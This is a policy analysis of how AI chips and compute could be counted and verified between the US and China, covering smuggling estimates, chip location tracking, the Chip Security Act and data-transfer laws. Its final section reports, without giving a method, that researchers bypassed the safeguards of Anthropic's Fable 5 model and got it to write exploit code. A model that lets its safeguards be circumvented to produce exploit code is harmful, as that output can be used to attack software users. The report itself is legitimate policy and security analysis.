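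The largest gap is in the United States, because a chip that stays there generates no export record beyond its place in a total on an H200 application. ChinaTalk estimates the world's stock of AI compute at about 20 million H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100, and estimates that China has access to roughly 2.8 million of them. Most of the other 17 million are presumably available to American companies, and an error of less than 2 percent in counting them would be enough to hide the run in the example. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to consider American records as inadequate as Washington considers China's.

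### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations of smuggling to China and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore.

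Epoch AI then estimated how much smuggling has gone unreported. It started from known diversions and assumed that investigators had found 10 to 80 percent of the total, with 25 percent as its middle guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That gave about 530,000. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in the Chinese market by what each was likely to sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute.

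| Estimate | Period | Middle value | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Press reports, online listings, dealers' sales |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The CNAS figure for 2024, plus a simulation for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known diversions, plus a model of the Chinese market |

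The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI built its market model on the same study. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk raised its middle estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public.

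Trade statistics offer a more independent check on Epoch AI's total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of compute in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is a plausible amount for one route within Epoch AI's total.

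The mismatch also suggests that Beijing may be able to count many of the chips that Washington has lost track of. Selling these chips breaks American law but, as Epoch AI notes, not Chinese law, so an importer has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than from Malaysian officials. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, likewise used Chinese government records, along with Southeast Asian trade data, to trace how Nvidia chips probably reach China, including one route through universities. Whether Beijing would put the chips on a shared register depends partly on what would happen to their owners, since declaring a chip would identify a company that the United States could punish. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for the owners of declared chips, which American enforcement officials would dislike.

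The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to count chips even when the seller is looking for them. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

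If Nvidia is right, the total for Epoch AI's list of known cases falls from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to 170,000. If Nvidia is wrong, one customer lost enough chips, most of them the faster Blackwells, to supply more than a third of the secret run. No outsider has established whether Nvidia is right, and the company that sold the chips did the audit. Inspectors under an agreement would need to be more independent and have the right to enter warehouses as well as data centers.

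Simple physical checks can help officials detect diversion. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An official who compared import records with electricity connections could have asked questions early. Congress is considering the more ambitious Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build in ways of detecting diversion.

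### Chips abroad, and how wide the uncertainty is

Until the November rule, renting was the easier way for Chinese companies to use the best American chips. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others, which was generally legal as long as the chips' owner was not Chinese. ChinaTalk added up the known rental projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. By its estimate of about a million H100-equivalents, renting is China's largest source of compute.

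In the table, the last column divides the width of each range by the 290,000 chips of the example.

| China's source of compute | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Width of range, in 100-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 0.6 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 4.0 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 1.9 |
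| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 4.1 |

Legal imports are the only category in which the uncertainty is too small to hide the run by itself. ChinaTalk's figures are most certain for these imports because the sellers are listed companies that publish their sales. This is a fairly direct measure of how useful legal trade is to a register.

Unlike smuggled chips, a rented server in Johor sits in a known building with a known owner and a large electricity bill, so inspectors can count it if Malaysia lets them in. But they cannot tell from the building whose model it is training. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that covered only chips on their own soil would miss a Chinese training run in Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use this compute for large-scale training because of delays over long distances, but that seems a weak obstacle,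 since most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster.

The November rule should improve the records on renting, because data centers that want to keep their Chinese customers must now apply for a licence and describe those customers. But the records won't cover data centers that don't apply. If BIS refuses most applications, Chinese companies will look for the same compute in smuggled chips or Chinese ones.

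### The H200 orders that did not come

Licensed H200 sales leave better records than any other way for China to get advanced chips. According to Feith, China had received none of the chips by April 2026, four months after Washington agreed to the sales. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had arrived by November. That many would need about two years to complete a run of 10^27 operations.

The American government presents the sales as open but conditional. BIS wrote the January rule so that China would get chips only after American customers had theirs, would never receive more than half as many, and could not quietly pass them on to military users. A Chinese company that buys under these terms discloses its security arrangements and the names of its remote customers to the US government. Buyers might reasonably hesitate, but the administration can say that they must accept these terms to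 get a chip far better than anything China can make in quantity.

Lizzi Lee's account of the slowed purchases showed that the argument in Beijing was about dependence. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, likewise describes the Chinese government as trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry. Feith also suggests that Chinese companies may be holding out for Blackwells, or may already be getting better chips through smuggling and rental.

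The American conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because China had restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, before those conditions existed. Beijing's preference for domestic production seems to have been at least as important. Access to smuggled and rented Blackwells must have made that preference easier to maintain, though nobody has measured by how much.

The result is perverse for the count of chips. The United States offered to sell China chips subject to laboratory tests, site security checks and customer lists, and China took about 40,000. But it has probably acquired several hundred thousand others that are not in any licence file.

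### Subsidies and the factories they add

Subsidies affect the count of AI chips by influencing where chips are made. The US CHIPS Act bars companies that accept its money from materially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, and companies that break this rule must repay the grant. China launched its third national chip fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aims to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise Europe's share of world production to 20 percent by 2030. Japan has paid for much of a TSMC plant in Kumamoto and is financing Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips at a plant in Hokkaido.

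Many of these factories are irrelevant to AI. European plants mostly serve carmakers and industrial customers, and a register could ignore any plant that cannot make a competitive AI processor. The register would need to include TSMC's Arizona plant, which was built with an American grant and has made wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Rapidus if it succeeds. Inspectors who could once have concentrated on Taiwan and South Korea would then also have to cover the United States and Japan.

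The burden is real but modest, since adding even ten plants to the fewer than 20 that Scher and Thiergart counted leaves a list that a small inspectorate could manage. Each plant does need careful monitoring, because some chips on every wafer are defective and a plant can understate how many work. If it reports that half its chips work when 60 percent do, it can divert a sixth of its good chips without using any extra wafers. Unlike the theft of a single shipment, this diversion can continue every month until someone notices.

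Outsiders can cross-check a count of AI chips against the sales records of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which show how many processors a plant could have finished. The December 2024 export controls on that memory push China towards making its own, and to the extent that it succeeds, outsiders lose this check.

Moving chip production home also replaces a foreign supplier's records with domestic ones. The domestic records are weaker evidence for a chip count because the US government has authority over a plant in Arizona but not over a Taiwanese foundry.

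Subsidies could help with the count, because a government that pays for a factory can attach conditions. CHIPS Act recipients already have to notify the Commerce Department of significant expansions they plan in China. It would be a small step to also require them to log every wafer and finished AI chip by serial number, in a form that an outside inspector could audit. Japan, the European Union and China could add the same condition to their own grants. Keeping the log would cost very little compared with the subsidy.

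So far, politicians have used the conditions on chip subsidies to keep foreigners out. Feith supports the Chip EQUIP Act, a bill that would bar subsidised American plants from using chipmaking equipment from companies tied to adversary governments. No one has proposed a bill letting inspectors from those governments read a plant's production log, and it is hard to imagine one passing without a wider agreement.

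### How many AI chips China makes

American records barely cover the chips made in Chinese factories. ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, which together equal about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and smaller designers supply most of the remaining 200,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk took most of these figures from company reports. Several of the designers plan stock market listings, which should yield better figures.

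Estimates for 2026 differ more. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, a Blackwell chip. At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell, the ratio used above, that is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The same source puts American output at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei would make about 1 to 2 percent as much.

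The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed, for the sake of argument, an upper bound of two million Huawei chips in 2026 and found that they would still amount to only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. If each matched a 910C, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s. The lower estimates of Huawei's chip count deserve more weight than the upper bound of two million.

Even so, the low and high ends of the Institute for Progress range differ by about 245,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the 10^27 run in about four months. The gap also exceeds the 145,000 at which Baker and colleagues would set the alarm threshold. Outside estimates alone therefore cannot rule out a large secret run on Chinese chips. If China declared output at the bottom of the range but actually produced the amount at the top, no foreign analyst could show from public evidence that the declaration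 was false.

Such a run is less likely than one would expect from the numbers alone. The chips would have to work as advertised, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's do. Someone would have to gather them into large clusters and keep them secret. The run would also use about a sixth of all the AI compute inside China, while executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek already complain publicly of shortages. A government could still order it, but Chinese companies and their customers would feel the loss of computing power.

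China has also published its own figure. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that put Chinese AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100 in the arithmetic used here, so the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official measured speed at the same numerical precision. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal, smuggled and domestically made chips add up to 1.8 million. The two totals are close, but ChinaTalk's ranges are so wide that the agreement proves little. It does suggest that someone in Beijing is already counting the country's AI compute.

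### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

If export controls cause China to build its own chip industry sooner, most Chinese compute will eventually be missing from American records. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued for years that the controls are speeding up China's chip industry and that Washington should keep China dependent on American hardware instead. The trend fits his account. In 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei made about 200,000 of its 910B chips while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips, mostly weakened models. By ChinaTalk's later count, the stock of Chinese-made compute was almost twice that of legal imports.

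Feith replies that Beijing would have done this anyway. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it, and its drive for self-reliance in chips began before 2022. The creation of the first state chip fund in 2014 supports him, as does China's decision to decline H20 sales after Washington reopened them.

The H20 case is weaker evidence than it looks, though. By mid-2025 Chinese buyers had faced three years of tightening rules, and Washington had banned the H20 in April and allowed its sale again in July. Buyers treated that way will want a second supplier, whatever their government's long-term plans. Beijing has not had a reliable supply of American chips since 2022, so what it would have done with one is unknown.

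A ban on chip exports gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many good chips Huawei can have made. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the limited quality of Huawei's chips to the machine restrictions, which have left its main manufacturer, SMIC, using production technology that the leading foundries moved past long ago. Feith says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still weaker than Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

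The export controls have probably increased Chinese demand for Chinese chips, but restricted the supply by more. That balance could shift, particularly if the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers that Washington is pressing to follow its rules keep selling to China. Rhodium Group's projections show how much depends on this balance. They give the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production.

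| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese growth | 2030, strong Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese rentals routed through big American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Tighter, with smuggling and rentals suppressed and H200 licences withdrawn | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Tighter controls preserve a larger American lead in every column, but they leave inspectors with a worse record of China's compute, because a growing share of it would come from Chinese factories. Under the looser policy, American cloud companies would see, and could log, much of what Chinese firms compute, and more chips would enter China through licences. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either.

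China's lag in chip quality matters greatly for the competition but is less reassuring to an inspector. Even the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output equals about 155,000 H100s, while a government willing to wait a year for the result needs about 79,000.

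## Location tracking in chips and the dispute over who controls it

A chip register goes out of date whenever somebody moves a chip, and in-person inspections are slow and, as the Megaspeed case showed, can be inconclusive. American legislators want chips to be able to prove their location over the internet. Exporters could then catch smuggling, and treaty inspectors could confirm that a declared chip was still in its declared data center. Beijing, however, first encountered the technology as a way to enforce American export controls.

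### How a chip shows where it is

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret number, called a key, that it can use to sign messages in a way nobody without the key can imitate. To check a chip's location, a computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs and returns the number, and the server checks the signature and records how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because nobody knows the number until the server sends it.

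The delay caps the distance, since no signal outruns light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 10 milliseconds over optical fiber, the chip is within about 1,000 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster through air, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a more cautious limit is 1,500 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

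*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must lie inside all their circles at once. The time the chip takes to compute its signature makes the result less precise, since each millisecond the server can't account for adds 100 km to the circle's radius.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates timing a chip's replies to a server, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, as the most feasible way to check locations. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not neighboring warehouses. Near a border, the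 server must be close to the chip. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in, while a 1-millisecond reply would put it within 100 km of the server and inside Vietnam.

The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also reports that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100.

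### What a correct reply leaves open

A correct reply proves that whatever holds the chip's key was inside the circle at that moment, but not that the chip was there. Someone with a laboratory and physical access to the chip might extract the key, leave a small computer in the authorised building to answer the server, and ship the chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key. The method recognised up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests.

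A cheat can also tamper with the network. Adding delay is easy, but it only makes the chip look farther away, which should raise suspicion. Making the chip look closer is harder, but a fast private cable will do it if the server estimates distance from the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which takes indirect routes. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary who gains control of a landmark server can falsify the timings.

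A missing response to a location check is also ambiguous, because the chip may be broken or packed in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million tracked chips would stop responding each year for innocent reasons, or 12 a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

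Even a perfect location check can't show whose model a chip is training. It also doesn't cover chips that lack the function, which currently include all of Huawei's. In the example of the secret training run that needs 290,000 chips, location checks could reveal that registered chips had gone missing, but they could not find a hidden cluster of unregistered ones.

### The H20 summons

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, possibly including periodic check-ins with a server, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell officials to explore using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries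 of concern".

China reacted before any such requirement existed. On July 21 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors that give outsiders hidden access, and recommended domestic chips for sensitive posts. Ten days later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, the weakened chip that Washington had just allowed back on sale.

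Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. In it, the regulator asserted that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems but described no test of an H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely.

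The main threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the regulator took less than two months to fail the American memory maker Micron in such a review, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. A summons is not a penalty in Chinese law, and the fines that might have followed were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company, a trivial amount for Nvidia.

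China later restricted imports of the H20 that year, though it is unclear how much the fear of tracking contributed. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism also rose because Bessent and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had publicly called the H20 a fourth-rate product whose sale would hold back Huawei. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it had reason to welcome the backdoor story whether or not it believed it. Even without a working device, the proposed American tracking requirement was enough to give Beijing a public argument against an American chip.

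### The H200's detour through an American laboratory

The H200 raised a similar problem, because the January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips bound for China. The obvious purpose is to confirm that the chips match the licence. But TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the rule sends chips through the United States when they would otherwise have no reason to go there.

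An official who took the H20 notice seriously would see the testing route through an American laboratory as an opportunity to alter the chips. The laboratory's independence would offer little reassurance, because a firm on American soil must obey American law. But the testing route probably isn't the main reason so few H200s reached China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the offer of H200s did not appear to change China's push for domestically made chips. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

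Both sides might accept tests at a laboratory in a third country, with Chinese engineers watching. Washington would give up little by agreeing to this if its only aim were to confirm the chips' speed.

### The Chip Security Act in the defense bill

The Act has become less specific about technology as it has moved through Congress. The version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 required chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version filed in June 2026 requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, and gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement (House Rules Committee, 2026).

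Timed replies are now only one of the permitted methods. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 also allows periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose among the methods. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could move the evidence before an audit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the same concern arises in nuclear inspections.

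The chip industry fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

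On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and that BIS audits use its records. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

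Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that leaders of both chambers had already consented and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects are good, but as of early December it was not law and the final text had not been released.

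Two other bills are advancing alongside the Act. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced all three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials will therefore see the location requirement, correctly, as part of a package meant to deny China chips.

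### Does export enforcement spoil the technology for treaties?

A country whose access to chips is restricted has practical reasons to object to location tracking. A device that reports a chip's location to a hostile government helps that government cut off the supply, so the better the device works, the more the country loses by accepting it. Location reporting also needs software that the manufacturer can update, and the same channel could carry an instruction to slow the chip down or switch it off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses chips that determine their own location and restrict their operation in a prohibited place.

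Supporters of the Act answer that it rules this out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* maintains that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A Chinese lawyer would notice that chipmakers could still add such mechanisms and that a later Congress could still require them.

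Suspicion extends beyond Beijing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into American and allied systems. Nvidia's position has also shifted in a way that will not reassure customers. In July 2025 it denied offering anyone remote access to its chips, and sixteen months later it made location reporting compulsory for a class of foreign customers. The two positions are compatible, because customers install the Fleet Intelligence software themselves and reporting a chip's location does not let Nvidia control it, but few people who already suspected Nvidia will care about that distinction.

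Avellar and Grunewald defend early deployment because they think export enforcement offers a narrow setting in which to test the methods that a broad AI agreement would later need. Some lessons should carry over. Running the system on 100,000 chips will show how often working chips fail to respond and how much network traffic distorts the timing. Inspectors have already learned something about fraud from enforcement. American prosecutors allege that staff connected with Super Micro set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to satisfy inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines run.

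But under export controls, the cheater is usually a company or a smuggling ring, and the verifier is a government that trusts Nvidia. Under a treaty, China would have to check Nvidia chips in the United States, and the suspect would be the American government. If Washington obtained copies of the chips' keys from Nvidia, it could use them to answer location checks in place of chips that had left the declared site. A Chinese inspector could run the landmark servers personally and time every reply accurately but still not detect this, because the keys could have been copied at the factory where they were installed. American inspectors would face the same problem with Huawei chips.

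So the reply does not address Beijing's concern. Early deployment can prove that location checks work for the party that controls the keys, but it cannot make the other party trust them, and the H20 episode suggests that it makes trust harder to build. The added distrust is probably limited to devices inside the chip that one country's companies make and update. The regulator's complaint would not apply to a monitoring device that Chinese engineers had helped to design.

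### Designs that both sides might trust

Joint control of the keys would address the weakness most directly. Each chip could carry two keys, one installed under each government's supervision, and a valid reply would need both signatures. The chip could also refuse any software update that both governments had not signed, which would remove the fear that one side could shut it down remotely. Cryptographers have long known how to require several signatures, but no AI chip on sale works this way. Existing chips could not easily be converted. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100 can reliably stop someone from reinstalling older, less secure software, and think new chips may be necessary.

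Publishing the design helps only if the finished device matches it, so both sides would need to take apart and inspect samples. If one in a hundred monitoring devices had a hidden alteration, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling 300 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, which the treaty's members could afford. Recognising an alteration among billions of transistors would be harder. A small separate device that only does monitoring would be far easier to examine, and both countries could make it with older production technology.

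One such proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), pairs the AI chip with a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor enforces whatever rules the parties have agreed on. Scher and Thiergart expect adding location checks to a working FlexHEG to take less than a year. They point out that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, since it could govern what a chip does wherever it is. That power also makes the device frightening if only one side controls it.

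Other methods do not require trusting the chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe random return requests, in which an inspector names a few chips by serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a country's three million declared chips had been secretly moved, 50 random requests would have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The deadline suits export controls, where the aim is to show that the chip was in the right country. Under a treaty, a government could fly the chip in from a hidden site overnight, so inspectors stationed at the data center would have to require that it be produced within minutes.

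Arms inspectors are most familiar with sensors outside the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and nuclear inspectors also use laser scanners that detect anything crossing a boundary around guarded items. Either could show that no chips had left a hall. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) goes further, with a method intended to let a cluster's operator prove, from the data entering and leaving the cluster, that nobody ran an undeclared job, without requiring the inspector to trust the processors.

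| Design | What the inspecting side must trust | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies under the chipmaker's control | The chipmaker and its government | In use, on about 1 percent of the world's AI compute at most |
| Hardware fingerprints in place of keys | The first measurement of each chip | Small-scale tests |
| Two keys and jointly signed updates | Its own key and its samples of the hardware | Standard cryptography, but no AI chip built for it |
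| Open, jointly inspected secure processor (FlexHEG) | Its own examination of the device | Research |
| Random return of named chips | That the owner cannot fetch a chip in time | Unused, but feasible within about a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Cameras and laser scanners | Equipment that it supplied or examined | Routine in nuclear inspection, but not in data centers |
| Monitoring a cluster's traffic from outside | The monitoring equipment | Research |

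Designs that avoid trusting a rival's chips require more access to its data centers. A landmark server can check a chip from another city, but cameras, scanners and traffic monitors must sit inside the data center, which revives the fear of spying. For that reason, Avellar and Grunewald rate timed replies as "not invasive" and on-site inspections as "invasive." CSET wants a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the landmark servers. Beijing is unlikely to accept this, but a body certified by both governments could run the same servers.

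## Data localization and restrictions on access to AI models

Finding out what a model can do requires testing it; verifying the location of the chip it runs on is not enough. Testers in two countries who want to work together need to share test material, access to the model, and reports of what went wrong. Data localization laws obstruct some of this sharing, mostly between private organisations. In 2026, American control over who may use American models obstructed far more of it, for allies as well as for China.

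### What the data laws catch

China's Data Security Law of 2021 created a category called important data. Regulations in force since January 2025 define it as data that concerns certain fields, groups or regions, or reaches a certain precision and scale, and that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Under measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2022, a company or university that wants to send important data abroad must assess the risks itself and then apply for a security review. The regulator has 45 working days to decide, or longer in complicated cases. Sending abroad personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000, triggers the same review.

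This definition is so broad that it could cover almost any test of a dangerous ability, but in March 2024 the regulator narrowed it in practice. Exporters may treat data as ordinary unless an authority has told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. Data from academic cooperation may also leave China without a review if it contains no personal information or important data. Researchers in Shanghai can therefore normally send test questions they have written to London.

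The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts access to Americans' personal data and certain government-related data by six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Americans may not sell or license such data in bulk to these countries or to people and companies tied to them. Some employment, supplier and investment contracts that would expose the data are legal only if they meet federal security requirements. Bulk means more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, 10,000 for health or financial records and 100,000 for everyday identifiers such as names linked to device numbers.

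Most safety work falls outside the American rule. The rule exempts official US government business, including work by contractors and grantees, and covers only data about people. It applies to commercial dealings, so it also excludes research partnerships in which nobody pays for data. It might still cover a joint test in which two institutes exchange data, as they naturally would, because a lawyer might call the exchange a form of payment.

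| Safety exchange | China's security review | US Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions that researchers wrote | Applies only if an authority has classed the subject as important | Does not apply |
| Users' conversations, as evidence of misuse | Applies above a million people, or 10,000 if sensitive | Applies to paid transfers that contain bulk health, financial or similar records |
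| Human genomes, for testing biology models | Applies above the personal-data thresholds, and separate rules on genetic resources also apply | Applies to paid transfers above 100 people |
| Genomes of dangerous viruses | Probably applies | Does not apply, since the rule covers human data |
| Logs from an attack on a power grid | Probably applies | Rarely applies |

Neither law would do much to stop an exchange that the two governments had agreed on, because China can approve an export whenever it chooses and the United States can treat the exchange as official business. The laws matter more for companies and universities, which have to guess how a regulator will see them.

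### The Mythos episode

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to repair their own systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that a Chinese think tank asked for access and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

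On June 9 the company released a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the order that barred foreigners from both and led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone.

The reason for the order is still in dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced it to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to S&P Global, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler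 told members of Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因* (2026), a Taiwanese article, cites a Semafor report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, the government had a better reason than the Amazon report alone, though one that would apply to Mythos and hardly to Fable.

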